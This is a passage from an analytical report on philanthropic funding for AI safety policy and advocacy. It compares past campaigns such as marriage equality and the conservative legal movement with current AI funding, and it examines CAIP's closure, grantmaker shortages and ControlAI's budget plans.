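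The large funders themselves contributed partly by being patient. When New York's senate unexpectedly rejected a marriage bill in 2009, Gill replied to his political adviser, "That's sad. What's next?" His political fund then helped unseat three senators who had voted no, and the bill passed in 2011.

Foundations could also legally fund most of the work. Freedom to Marry raised about 80% of its money for charitable public education and 20% for its 501(c)(4) activities. In Maine, charities worked on public opinion first, and groups that could campaign freely took over as the vote approached.

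### The conservative legal movement

Conservatives found in the 1970s that winning elections did little to reverse liberal court rulings, according to the Cato Institute's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*. They were also reacting to earlier philanthropy. The Ford Foundation and others had put enormous sums into legal clinics and public-interest law firms, Steven Teles said in a 2014 interview, *Long Before McCutcheon, Conservatives Invested in Pushing Our Legal Culture Rightward*.

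The first conservative imitations achieved little. In *The Conservative Legal Movement and Its Impact*, Treat blames their donors' business interests, which limited the cases these law firms could take. Many filed supporting briefs in other people's lawsuits instead of bringing their own. A company may want relief from one regulation without wanting judges to rethink the law behind it.

Later donors supported people and institutions with longer-term goals. The Federalist Society brought conservative law students together with professors and judges. The Law and Economics Center taught economic reasoning to legal scholars and judges, and new law firms such as the Institute for Justice chose cases on principle. Teles examined the internal papers of several of these groups for *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* and found no master plan. Their founders learned by trial and error, and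 Philanthropy Daily gives much of the credit to donors who kept supporting them.

In *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, Somin (2009) considers Teles's most important finding to be that legal change requires both demand and a supply of trained advocates, law firms and judges who can carry it out. City Journal's *Unfinished Legal Business* gives an example from 2005, when President George W. Bush nominated Harriet Miers, a loyal aide, to the Supreme Court. Conservative lawyers had spent 30 years preparing better-qualified candidates and objected so strongly that she withdrew. Bush chose Samuel Alito instead.

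The largest results took even longer. Justices appointed by Republican presidents have held six of the nine seats on the Supreme Court since 2020, and the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Donors were only partly responsible, because these results also depended on when justices died or retired and on Donald Trump's narrow victory in 2016. But the movement had candidates ready whenever a seat became vacant.

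Nobody has a firm total for what the conservative legal movement cost. The John M. Olin Foundation, one of its main backers, gave away more than $370 million before closing in 2005, but that covers all its causes over several decades. In 2021, Barre Seid gave $1.6 billion to a trust run by Leonard Leo, a longtime leader of the Federalist Society. Conservatives had already won their majority on the Supreme Court by then, so money on that scale wasn't necessary for the movement's main success.

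### Nuclear security after MacArthur

The MacArthur Foundation began funding work on nuclear weapons in 1984, when few scholars outside government studied the subject. The foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* reports nearly 2,000 grants worth roughly $550 million, about $14 million a year. The money paid for fellowships, policy studies and contacts with Soviet and Russian experts. Krepon writes in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that people like him could not have made a career in arms control without such funders. Foundation-funded research also helped prepare the 1991 Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons.

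In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it would stop funding work on nuclear issues. It estimated that it had been providing about 45% of philanthropic funding for non-profit work in the field. Its recent strategy had focused on reducing the world's stocks of material for nuclear bombs. The foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* explains that it saw no "line of sight" to its ambitious goals in the time it had set. MacArthur was judging one strategy, so its decision is weak evidence about the value of the field as a whole. Grantees also can never show that they have prevented a nuclear war.

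MacArthur left the nuclear field gradually, spending more than $30 million on final grants between 2020 and 2023, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees*. Grantees still struggled, and in 2024 Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding* found that, of the programmes MacArthur was closing, the nuclear one had left its field in the most difficulty because so few other funders supported it. Other donors hadn't filled the gap, even though the war in Ukraine had made the risk of nuclear conflict more pressing.

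MacArthur's departure doesn't explain the whole decline. The forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* quotes totals from a database of peace and security grants. Funding fell from $83.7 million in 2018 to $33.5 million in 2020, before MacArthur announced its departure, and to $27.2 million in 2021. Some of that fall may reflect multi-year grants that the database records in a single year, or grants that foundations had not yet reported.

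AI safety depends on one funder even more than nuclear security did. Coefficient Giving provided about three-quarters of what the five largest safety funders gave in 2025. If it lost interest or concluded that it had no clear path to its goals, the field could also shrink faster. New donors from Anthropic would reduce that danger, but only if they chose grants independently and didn't all hold shares in the same company.

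### How the sums compare with AI policy

| Cause | Period | Average per year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 2008–2012 | $220 million | Pledges through ClimateWorks, for work in many countries |
| Nuclear security | 2016–2021 | $52 million | All recorded philanthropy |
| Marriage equality | 2004–2015 | $14 million | Gifts from the Collaborative's members |
| AI, outside technical research | 2025 | $243 million | Coefficient Giving only, including training and academic work |

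This comparison omits the conservative legal movement because there is no reliable total for its funding. The older figures are not adjusted for inflation, and prices have risen by roughly half since 2010. Even after adjusting for inflation, Coefficient's non-technical AI giving in 2025 was more than ten times the average for marriage equality. The real gap in advocacy funding is smaller, because the marriage figure leaves out most of the money for ballot campaigns and the AI figure includes a lot of work that isn't advocacy.

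One percent of Ransohoff's lower forecast would be $370 million a year, slightly more than the ClimateWorks pledges in today's money. A much larger AI policy budget would therefore be closer in size to the climate campaign, which lost its main bill, than to the campaign for same-sex marriage.

This doesn't show that AI policy has too much money. Same-sex marriage didn't cost any large industry money, and some of its donors came from companies such as Amazon. Carbon limits threatened the profits of oil and coal companies, which could spend heavily to block those limits. Mandatory audits or liability for AI developers would also cost companies money, so AI advocates may need a budget closer to the climate campaign's to achieve the same effect.

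### What the useful money had in common

Timing made a large difference. Nearly half of the Collaborative's money for Maine paid for work in 2010 and early 2011, well before the ballot campaign. Clean Energy Works started only after the House had passed the climate bill, when opponents were already protesting at town meetings. A donor who waits until an AI bill is close to a vote can still buy advertisements, but it will be too late to fund two years of research into what persuades people or to build a local group that legislators already know.

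Local groups also let the marriage campaign fight in states where it could win. After 2010 the Collaborative halved the number of states it funded and asked for polling before it paid. The climate campaign needed one national law and had no fallback when the Senate refused to pass it. AI advocates are in a better position because California, New York and Illinois have already passed AI laws. A federal ban on such state laws would therefore deprive them of a working strategy as well as those laws.

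Money was also more productive when donors disagreed. If Gill and his allies had controlled all the funding for marriage equality, nobody would have paid for the California lawsuit. The lawsuit might have ended in a damaging defeat, as its critics feared, so this example supports having several independent funders, not backing every risky idea. By contrast, *Design to Win* was an attempt to unite the largest foundations behind one set of priorities. In *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course*, Larry Kramer, then president of the Hewlett Foundation, later described ClimateWorks as having started out as the field's "800-pound gorilla". By then, ClimateWorks had stopped trying to dominate climate philanthropy.

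The conservative legal movement is the clearest example of donors preparing for an opportunity without knowing when it would come. They knew that a Supreme Court seat would become vacant, but not when. In AI policy, a serious accident or a change of control in Congress could create a similar opportunity. Trained staff and drafted bills keep their value until then, unless the technology changes so much that the drafts become useless.

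### How far these cases apply to AI

Conservatives took about 30 years to get from their first law firms to Alito's appointment, and same-sex marriage took 22 years to get from the Hawaii ruling to the national one. Many AI donors expect the most important decisions within five years, so they can copy the early spending and the variety of tactics but can't wait as long. A donor with a short horizon may be right to prefer a rushed campaign with a 10% chance of success to a patient one that would succeed too late. Pooley defended the climate campaign on much the same grounds.

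We also can't tell from four cases which features caused success. Marriage equality had patient donors, but it also had millions of gay people who came out to their families. Gill considered that by far the most important factor, and AI policy has no equivalent. Gun control has had majority support in polls comparable to that for same-sex marriage, but it has advanced much more slowly.

Successful campaigns also leave better records. Freedom to Marry and the Collaborative both published accounts of their own success, and Soskis had to rely on these and on books by participants. A foundation that funded a cause for 20 years without success has little reason to commission a history of it. Some of those failed campaigns may also have had local groups, varied tactics and loyal donors.

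## Is the field short of money, or of people and projects?

People who run AI advocacy groups complain that they can't raise money while research organisations receive tens of millions of dollars. The field's largest funder complains that it can't hire enough staff to give its money away. Both can be right, because a foundation's billions don't help a lobbying group until someone there approves a grant. A new donor can help at once if advocates mainly lack money, but if the field mainly lacks grantmakers, founders and experienced lobbyists, much of the new money could sit unspent or pay for weak work.

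### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy, or CAIP, was a 501(c)(4) that lobbied Congress for strict safety laws. Four volunteers with no political experience launched it in June 2023. Its model bill would have required private audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a new federal office block a release if the audit was inadequate. By January 2025, CAIP had ten staff and a budget of about $1.6 million a year.

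In under two years, CAIP's staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices. They reported that three offices had accepted their edits to draft bills, but those bills didn't pass, and CAIP kept the offices' names confidential. Outsiders therefore had little evidence for judging its work.

In 2024 the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was short of people. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, spent about 80 hours finding each new employee and about one hour raising a year's salary for that person. Several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. In 2025 CAIP ran short of money instead. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic and others declined to fund it, and by May it had $150,000 left, enough for about a month. It laid off most of its staff and stopped most of its work in June. CAIP says it would need about $150,000 a month for at least six months to restart, or about $900,000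 in total.

The five largest AI safety funders gave roughly $525 million that year, and CAIP's budget was 0.3% of that. The funders had enough money to keep CAIP open but chose to spend it elsewhere.

CAIP's own mistakes were part of the reason. A former CAIP policy staffer wrote that it had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two members of the founding team left early. The staffer had first blamed a general bias against advocacy, but gave these failings more weight after talking to people who knew the funders.

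Funders also had reasons to be wary of advocacy in general, because clumsy lobbying can turn AI safety into a partisan issue or help pass a bad law, while a weak research paper usually wastes only money. Some funders told CAIP that they had better options or that politics no longer looked promising. Others had heard from third parties that the group wasn't a good use of money. A reader of CAIP's appeal for donations warned that when every major funder has declined to fund a well-known group, they usually have a reason and little incentive to make it public.

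Green-Lowe replied that no donor had ever told CAIP its results were hard to verify, and that staff would gladly have taken donors along to meetings. The funders may have made a sound judgement, or a few bad references may have spread among people who talk to one another. Outsiders can't tell which, because the funders gave CAIP no specific criticisms. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode had large grants at about the same time, so funders were still paying for some advocacy.

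### Three researchers for every advocate

In spring 2025, Green-Lowe went through the websites and LinkedIn pages of US groups working on AI governance and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. He left out technical safety researchers, government employees and CAIP's ten staff, who he thought would soon have to leave the field. Counting all ten as advocates would have lowered the ratio to about 3.1.

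The count is rough because Green-Lowe classified people by job title, sometimes with what he called a snap judgement. He also kept the list private. Many people with "researcher" in their title also brief officials. He tried to allow for this by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professional advocates, which still gave 180 researchers to 65 advocates.

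Green-Lowe argues that research helps only if someone takes it to lawmakers, so adding researchers does little when there are few advocates. He listed eleven "orphaned" policies that researchers had proposed but nobody was drafting or promoting. Bills in Congress can also lack advocates. The Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a 2024 bill, would have provided $5 million to develop customer checks for companies that sell synthetic DNA, making it harder for a terrorist to order the ingredients of a weapon designed with AI. According to Green-Lowe, CAIP was the only organisation on the bill's list of endorsers.

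One reader objected that the field should propose far more policies than it drafts into bills. A few policies probably matter much more than the rest, and some that look promising turn out to be impractical or harmful. Green-Lowe agreed that five or ten ideas for every draft bill would be reasonable, but complained that nobody had the job of comparing the ideas, choosing some, writing the legislation and promoting it to Congress. This complaint is more persuasive than the three-to-one ratio of research to advocacy, because it identifies work that a donor could pay for. The ratio doesn't show what another advocate would achieve, and it could be right if research is slow and a few good lobbyists can present the results.

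*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, makes a similar case but relies on Green-Lowe's 2025 count, so it isn't independent evidence of a shortage. The author would like at least one advocate per researcher, and perhaps three. He concedes that some organisations are admitted to international institutions' meetings because they look like neutral experts, and that they could lose that access if they campaigned openly.

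CAIP's budget came to $160,000 per employee, including overheads. The table applies that figure to Green-Lowe's count to estimate the cost of reaching those targets, assuming the number of researchers stays the same.

| Target | Additional advocates | Added cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| One advocate per researcher | 147 | $23 million |
| Three advocates per researcher | 552 | $88 million |

CAIP paid below the market rate, so experienced staff might cost twice as much. Even then, hiring the 147 advocates in the first target would take less than 3% of the $1.73 billion that the five largest funders might give in 2026. Funders could afford that, but finding that many good advocates is harder, and CAIP's experience shows that hiring in a hurry can go wrong.

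### The case for giving to 501(c)(4)s

A 2026 appeal urged AI safety donors to give less to research charities and more to 501(c)(4)s, even without the tax deduction. Most foundations and donor-advised funds can't pay for unrestricted lobbying, and Coefficient Giving has to worry about its reputation when a group attacks particular companies. Individuals have more freedom, so the appeal concluded that their money would make the most difference at 501(c)(4)s.

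Two of its comparisons are weaker than they look. The first compares the more than $100 million that industry spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with the $310,000 spent by the largest AI safety 501(c)(4). CAIP had a budget five times that size, so the $310,000 probably covers only disclosed lobbying and leaves out most of what an advocacy group does.

The appeal also claimed that only three of the 158 grants Coefficient listed for 2025 were for policy work. A reader pointed out at least five more, each over $1 million, to Oxford's AI governance programme, Global Shield, the Center for a New American Security, GovAI and the Tarbell Center. The appeal's author, who had found the original three by searching for the word "policy", accepted the correction but replied that all five recipients are charities, so the shortage of 501(c)(4) money could still be real. But the correction undermines the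 idea that Coefficient pays for almost no policy work.

Another reader of the appeal objected that several charities that do advocacy are short of money too, including PauseAI US and Palisade Research, which publicises dangerous behaviour by AI systems. If that is right, donors whose money is already in a foundation or donor-advised fund can still help.

The former CAIP employee's best guess was that 2.5% of AI safety money, or about $20 million of $800 million a year, pays for direct advocacy. The likely range was 1% to 15%, or $8 million to $120 million, and the top of that range would be hard to call a shortage. The estimate is uncertain because it relies mainly on public grants, and donors often keep political gifts private.

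The estimate also predates the midterm elections, in which AI safety groups and their allies spent $44.4 million on candidates. Company staff gave some of that money, and much of it could not have paid for lobbying instead. Still, the spending shows that people worried about AI will now fund politics on a larger scale than they did in CAIP's time.

### Money waiting for grantmakers

Luke Muehlhauser, who runs Coefficient's AI governance team, gave the opposite diagnosis in May 2026. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, through grants and investments, but that most of the money was held up because very few people could find and check opportunities. He estimated that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million.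 Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually stay in an account for another year.

Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, so he had a reason to stress their importance. But Coefficient's behaviour fits his account. It had extended the application deadline because too few people applied, and it often ended hiring rounds with fewer new staff than it wanted. It had also closed its call for AI governance proposals, partly to free staff, who now spend more time identifying gaps, designing organisations to fill them and persuading people to run them. Muehlhauser said dozens of such projects were needed, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialist auditors. Creating projects this way takes far more staff time per dollar than choosing among applications.

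The writer Scott Alexander was not convinced. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well: Palisade, Apollo Research, METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities), MATS (which trains safety researchers) and the Tarbell Center. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires temporary evaluators, sometimes including him, to spend a month or two reviewing applications and then direct millions of dollars. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do the same, and that if it doesn't, the fund may be doing harm and ought to stop.

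Muehlhauser declined to discuss the five groups individually but gave four reasons why a good organisation might lack money. More grantmakers would address only two of them.

| Why the gap remains | What would close it |
|---|---|
| The group wants to depend less on Coefficient | Money from other donors |
| More money would do good, but less than Coefficient's other grants | A donor with a lower bar or different priorities |
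| The group became able to spend more soon after its last grant | Staff time to look at it again |
| The group is in Coefficient's queue | Staff time to reach it sooner |

Muehlhauser added that Alexander's information might have been out of date, because a group might have just won a large grant that few people knew about. He also knew things about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees that made him doubt them, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have chosen differently. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient tell the fund which groups Coefficient doubted and which it hadn't yet evaluated. Sharing even part of that information would take little effort and could direct other donors' money to groups still waiting for review.

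Alexander is right about established organisations. A donor with $50 million could have funded all five on his list without hiring anyone, and most had already passed Coefficient's checks at least once. But the list is mainly research, training and journalism, so it doesn't show that lobbying groups could use $10 million each. CAIP doesn't fully fit Muehlhauser's account, because Coefficient had considered the group and turned it down. More grantmakers might have considered it more fully, but they might still have said no.

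### How many people would it take to give away $5 billion?

Donors with AI fortunes might give about $47 billion a year to all causes if they carry out their plans. If about a tenth went to AI safety and policy, someone would have to choose recipients for roughly $5 billion a year. Each funder's expected 2026 giving per AI safety staff member gives a rough idea of how many people that would require.

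| Basis | Money moved per person | Staff needed for $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: $1 billion, 70 staff | $14 million | 350 |
| Longview: $350 million, 13 staff | $27 million | 186 |
| Muehlhauser's lower figure for a new grantmaker | $30 million | 167 |
| OpenAI Foundation: $250 million, 2 staff | $125 million | 40 |

The five largest funders have about 101 such staff and would need roughly 85 to 250 more to match Longview's or Coefficient's ratio. A former Coefficient grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. The staff totals above presumably include managers and others who support these grantmakers, which would help explain why Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to move twice as much money as Coefficient's average.

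Growth on this scale is possible but not quick. Longview went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient's technical safety team tripled. If the five funders doubled their staff every year, they would have 350 people in just under two years. But Coefficient's staff for catastrophic risks grew only about 2 to 2.5 times between 2022 and 2025. At that pace, reaching 350 would take four to five and a half years. Muehlhauser said that recent graduates can do the generalist jobs well, but that they need experienced managers, whom Coefficient also struggles to find. (A commenter noted that the four successful graduates he mentioned had all been to Harvard or Oxford.)

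How many staff a funder needs also depends on what it funds. Renewing a $20 million grant to a group the funder already knows needn't take much longer than checking a new $200,000 project. Two people at the OpenAI Foundation can give away $250 million if they make a few very large grants. A funder that gave reliable groups multi-year grants would need fewer grantmakers, although it would take longer to notice if a group's work got worse.

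If advocacy received a tenth of the $5 billion, or $500 million, 19 to 35 people could handle the grants at Longview's and Coefficient's ratios. Funders could find that many within a year or so, but those people would have to judge political work. Green-Lowe counted about four people with academic backgrounds for each political advocate on the main grantmaking teams, and thought this led funders to favour research. One AI governance grantmaker replied that working as an advocate teaches less than outsiders expect, because results come slowly and advocates often disagree about what worked. That is a fair point about experience on a single campaign, but a less convincing reason to do without people who know Congress, since Teles and Schmitt found that judging advocates depends on long contact with the field.

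Green-Lowe also wanted funders to publish their criteria. In a previous job he had helped counties award homelessness grants using written scoring criteria, so applicants knew in advance what counted. A score for the number of meetings held would be easy to game, but a funder could explain what it expected an advocacy group to achieve with $1 million. If funders had done so, CAIP might have changed its plans, or shut down before it had hired ten people.

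### Lobbyists, founders and managers

The field trains many more researchers than lobbyists. One survey of the job market forecasts that research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Governance fellowships may produce a few hundred. In 2025, the former CAIP employee knew of no governance fellowship that trained people specifically for advocacy. The survey found a need for experienced political staff and for people who understand both AI and policy, but its author had little recent evidence from policy groups.

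A fellowship can't quickly produce someone with ten years of contacts in the Senate. Such people already exist in Washington, but they often have families and mortgages and won't join a group that only has enough money for six months. When CAIP offered lower salaries in 2024, it attracted applicants with "serious and obvious problems". Green-Lowe thinks funders should promise several years of support and pay for headhunters, who charge about 20% of a new employee's salary. For a lobbyist earning $250,000, the fee is $50,000, which is small compared with what a group loses by leaving the job empty.

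A group that can't wait can hire an outside lobbying firm and have a former lobbyist's contacts within weeks. In 2024, several lobbyists at one firm worked for both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of California's vetoed bill. The disadvantage is that a lobbyist with a dozen clients has less reason to learn the details of AI safety and may not want to fight a company that could be the next client.

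Some trained people can't find jobs, which suggests that money is part of the problem, because groups can't advertise posts that nobody has agreed to fund. A British lobbyist with five or six years' experience wanted to move into AI safety and found only one or two suitable openings in six to twelve months, though one person's search in Britain is limited evidence about Washington.

Evidence of a shortage of founders is thinner. Muehlhauser has projects that need them, but the job-market survey found no solid data either way. Potential founders may exist but lack the right skills. AI safety programmes select people for research ability, and a good researcher who starts a lobbying group still has to learn to manage staff and deal with legislators. Training helps with budgets and hiring, but much of the rest takes years of practice and mistakes to learn. A new group also needs someone to run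 its operations, and experienced people who understand the field are rare. Without one, a director like Green-Lowe ends up writing legislation, recruiting staff and applying for grants at the same time.

### Groups that Republicans trust

Republicans will hold the White House until January 2029, and most bills need votes from both parties in the Senate. Groups that conservatives trust should therefore be in demand. However, according to a January 2025 account, Open Philanthropy had stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, including the Foundation for American Innovation.

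The shortage here seems to come more from donors' choices than from a lack of concerned conservatives. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that about 40 current members of Congress, including 18 Republicans, have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control. Humans First, a conservative group sceptical of large AI companies, held town halls in ten cities in 2026. Donors who don't share Coefficient's constraints could support such work immediately.

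Donors can't buy trust quickly. If a think tank that has argued for free markets for 20 years tells a Republican senator that AI audits are reasonable, the senator may listen. A new group with the same message and a large grant from a Democratic donor might not get a meeting. Donors will probably do better by paying established conservatives to work on AI than by creating new groups.

### The attention of 535 offices

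Congress has 535 voting members, and more funding cannot increase that number. Green-Lowe guessed in 2025 that the average congressional aide has only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If so, a single half-hour meeting would take up all of that time. The figure is surely too low for aides on the committees that approved 11 AI bills in summer 2026, but many other offices may still give the subject very little time.

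CAIP's staff tried to see the main AI aides about once a quarter. With 406 meetings in almost two years, they could have seen only about 50 offices that often. Quarterly meetings with all 535 congressional offices would take 2,140 meetings a year, about ten times CAIP's pace, and ten groups of its size would cost around $16 million a year. Direct lobbying could therefore have grown a good deal at the time, but a budget of several hundred million dollars would mostly pay for more visits to the same aides.

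People disagree about whether repeated visits help. Some funders worry that a weak group takes up time that a better one needs. The former CAIP employee thought allied groups take little time from one another, because an aide who becomes interested in AI makes more time for it. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, came to a CAIP demonstration of AI risks and later attended other groups' events, but this is only one case, and Foster, a physicist, was probably already interested.

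*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues that funders are wrong to consider a group redundant when another already has the same message, because people rarely change their minds until they hear an argument from several independent sources. This supports funding groups with different members and politics, but it is a poor reason for one foundation to fund five similar groups, since an aide who learns who pays for them may count them as one source.

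Companies compete with advocates for legislators' time. Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and OpenAI together had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, though they also worked on taxes, privacy and many other issues. Advocates can get around some of this competition by bringing constituents, whom legislators have more reason to hear. They can also work in state capitals, where they have already had more success.

### What money can loosen, and how fast

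| What is short | What a donor can pay for | Likely time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Money at existing advocacy groups | Salaries and running costs | Weeks |
| Lobbying contacts | Outside firms | Weeks |
| Senior political staff | Multi-year contracts and headhunters | Three months to a year |
| Grantmakers | Temporary evaluators, then permanent staff | Months for a few, two to five years for hundreds |
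| Founders and managers | Training and small first grants | One to three years |
| Groups that Republicans trust | AI work at established conservative groups | Months, or several years for a new group |
| Congressional attention | Constituent organising and wider coverage of offices | Months, with no way to add hours |

These time estimates are rough, and a crisis could change several of them. After a serious accident, aides would quickly make time for AI, and experienced lobbyists might apply for jobs they now ignore. Groups would still need staff ready to respond to the aides' questions.

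Work on the slower items on the list also has to start before the new money arrives. Most Anthropic employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, but the new Congress meets in January. A group that waits for those donations before recruiting a senior lobbyist may not have one until the autumn or later. An existing funder could shorten the delay by guaranteeing the salary for three years now and letting new donors take over part of the cost if they appear.

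## How fast do returns fall as budgets grow?

Few advocacy groups say what they would do with many times their current budget, so it is hard to judge how quickly their returns fall as their budgets grow. ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), is an exception. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour describe what the group could do with $50 million, $500 million or $1 billion a year, and estimate its chances of success with the first two budgets.

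### ControlAI's record

ControlAI's staff write to legislators they have never met, brief those who agree to meet about the risk that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and then ask for their public support. ControlAI (2026) reports that a team of fewer than 15 had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026. The country figures below come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, published in May 2026.

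| Country | Staff | Briefings | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | About 3 | More than 160 meetings in 16 months | 125 legislators signed a statement; two debates in the House of Lords |
| Canada | 1 | About 100 lawmakers in nine months | Several parliamentary hearings |
| United States | About 1.2 | 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices | No bill by that date |

The group also gives the public tools for writing to politicians. On its page about its American work, ControlAI counts more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. About 30,000 people sent the first 160,000 messages, or roughly five each.

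The British statement calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" but doesn't mention a ban, so some of the 125 signatories may oppose one. Also, 32 of the signatories sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, which don't negotiate treaties.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares ControlAI's campaign with eight others in Britain and ranks it among the fastest. The others include Zero Hour and Friends of the Earth, which campaigned for climate laws, and the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union. Dividing the paper's figures by staff time makes the ranking less clear. Its two authors belong to a volunteer community that some ControlAI staff helped found, a conflict of interest they disclose.

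| Campaign | Legislators who signed | Staff working on parliament | Duration | Signatures per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Hour | 246 | 1–2 | 5.5 years | 22–45 |
| ControlAI | 125 | 3 | 16 months | 31 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 3–5 | 1 year | 17–29 |
| Friends of the Earth | 412 | 10–20 | 3.5 years | 6–12 |

ControlAI did well for a group with an unfamiliar subject and no contacts. Friends of the Earth collected the fewest signatures per staff member but still won the law it wanted, the Climate Change Act of 2008, so a donor who judged climate campaigns by signatures alone would have chosen the wrong one.

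By September 2026 ControlAI had moved from statements to legislation. It wrote the *UK ASI Draft Bill* with a parliamentary lawyer, and a supporter took a bill banning superintelligence to Parliament. The bill's sponsor conceded in PoliticsHome that it might not produce an international agreement by itself.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence the same month. Their bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The government would have to seek international agreements as well, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described the bill as unlikely to pass. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports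 that ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, but it is unclear how much the group contributed to the Sanders-Casar bill.

### What each budget would buy

| Activity | $50 million a year | $500 million to $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing Congress | About 18 staff | 36 to 54 staff, including people with strong contacts |
| State legislatures | About 6 staff in a few states | No figure given |
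| Other countries | Current British effort matched across the G7 and the EU's institutions | No figure given |
| Advertising | $16 million | Enough to reach every American at least a dozen times |
| Marketing staff | About 6, paid $100,000–200,000 | About 20, paid $200,000–400,000 |
| Other organisations | None | Grants to groups with different approaches |

With ten times the money, ControlAI would only double or triple its staff in Congress. Most of the rest would have to go to advertising, higher salaries and other groups. The plans for $1 billion add almost nothing to the plans for $500 million except more advertising.

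Some of the staffing estimates are optimistic. Miotti and colleagues expect 18 advocates to have time to meet every member of Congress within three to six months. They say that about one employee met 18 members in five months, but according to the May comparison, meeting those 18 took 1.2 employees nine months. At those rates, a team of 18 would need between 8 and 18 months to meet all 535 members. A larger team might work faster once it has a tested pitch, but it would also have to get meetings with the members who ignored the first invitation.

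### Checking the advertising sum

Advertisers pay for views by the thousand. ControlAI assumes a price of $3 to $23, with an average of about $9:

- At $23 per thousand: $16 million buys about 0.7 billion views
- At $9 per thousand: about 1.8 billion views
- At $3 per thousand: about 5.3 billion views

The arithmetic is right, but ControlAI also assumes that 60% of its advertising money will go to the United States. If the $16 million is a worldwide total, the American share is $9.6 million, which would buy about 1.1 billion views at the average price, not the roughly 2 billion the group expects there.

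Miotti and colleagues think people need to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. At 800 million views, near the low end of the range, each American adult would see the message only three times. ControlAI could instead show its advertisements to a tenth of adults, roughly 27 million people, about 30 times each.

People who remember a message may not act on it. ControlAI hopes to have 2 million subscribers within a year at this budget, and about 2% of its current subscribers respond when it asks them to contact a politician. If that rate held, each appeal would produce 40,000 messages, or about 90 per House district. Concentrating the messages in a few states would make them more noticeable.

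Some evidence of what such messages achieve comes from Britain, where subscribers sent more than 10,000 e-mails. ControlAI's supporters credit these with five to ten of the 125 signatures, or at least 1,000 e-mails per signature. By contrast, nearly half of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting.

Advertising also gets less efficient as it grows. ControlAI expects that spending 30 times as much would buy only 10 to 15 times as many views, or 4 times as many in the worst case. The average view would cost two to three times as much, or more than seven times as much in the worst case. Thirty times $16 million is $480 million, so a campaign of that size would need a total budget well above $500 million.

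### A 10% chance of a ban

Miotti and colleagues put the chance of an international ban at roughly 10% with $50 million a year and 30% with $500 million. If the chance would otherwise be zero, these guesses imply the following prices:

- First $50 million: $50 million ÷ 10 points = $5 million per percentage point
- Next $450 million: $450 million ÷ 20 points = $22.5 million per percentage point

ControlAI itself estimates that a dollar of the extra money in the larger budget achieves less than a quarter as much as a dollar of the first $50 million.

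The full cost per percentage point is probably higher at both budget levels. These are annual budgets, and three years of funding would triple the cost of each point. A ban might also happen without ControlAI. If the chance of a ban were already 4% because of other groups and events, the first $50 million would add only six points, at about $8.3 million each.

ControlAI calls the probabilities mostly gut feeling. Two of the three authors guessed separately and got similar answers. One of them began by estimating the odds of passing each obstacle, then worried that listing more obstacles would always lower the overall probability, and settled on an intuitive figure instead.

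Critics objected when ControlAI put the 10% figure in the title of its appeal. One asked for a forecasting record, and another saw no reason why the larger budget should give a 30% chance rather than 3% or 0.3%. ControlAI changed the title but defended the estimate, replying that any model of something as chaotic as public opinion would depend on guesses. Others pointed out that people often use rough probabilities just to show how confident they are. That is a reasonable defence of stating a number, but it doesn't give donors a reason to rely on ControlAI's estimate.

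ControlAI lists several obstacles to its success. It must keep a good internal culture while growing fast and continue to raise money, and its cost estimates must prove accurate. It must also make superintelligence one of the ten most important issues in the United States and two or three other major countries. Governments must then act on a correct understanding of the danger. Finally, either the major powers must agree to a ban, or a strong coalition must deter those that refuse.

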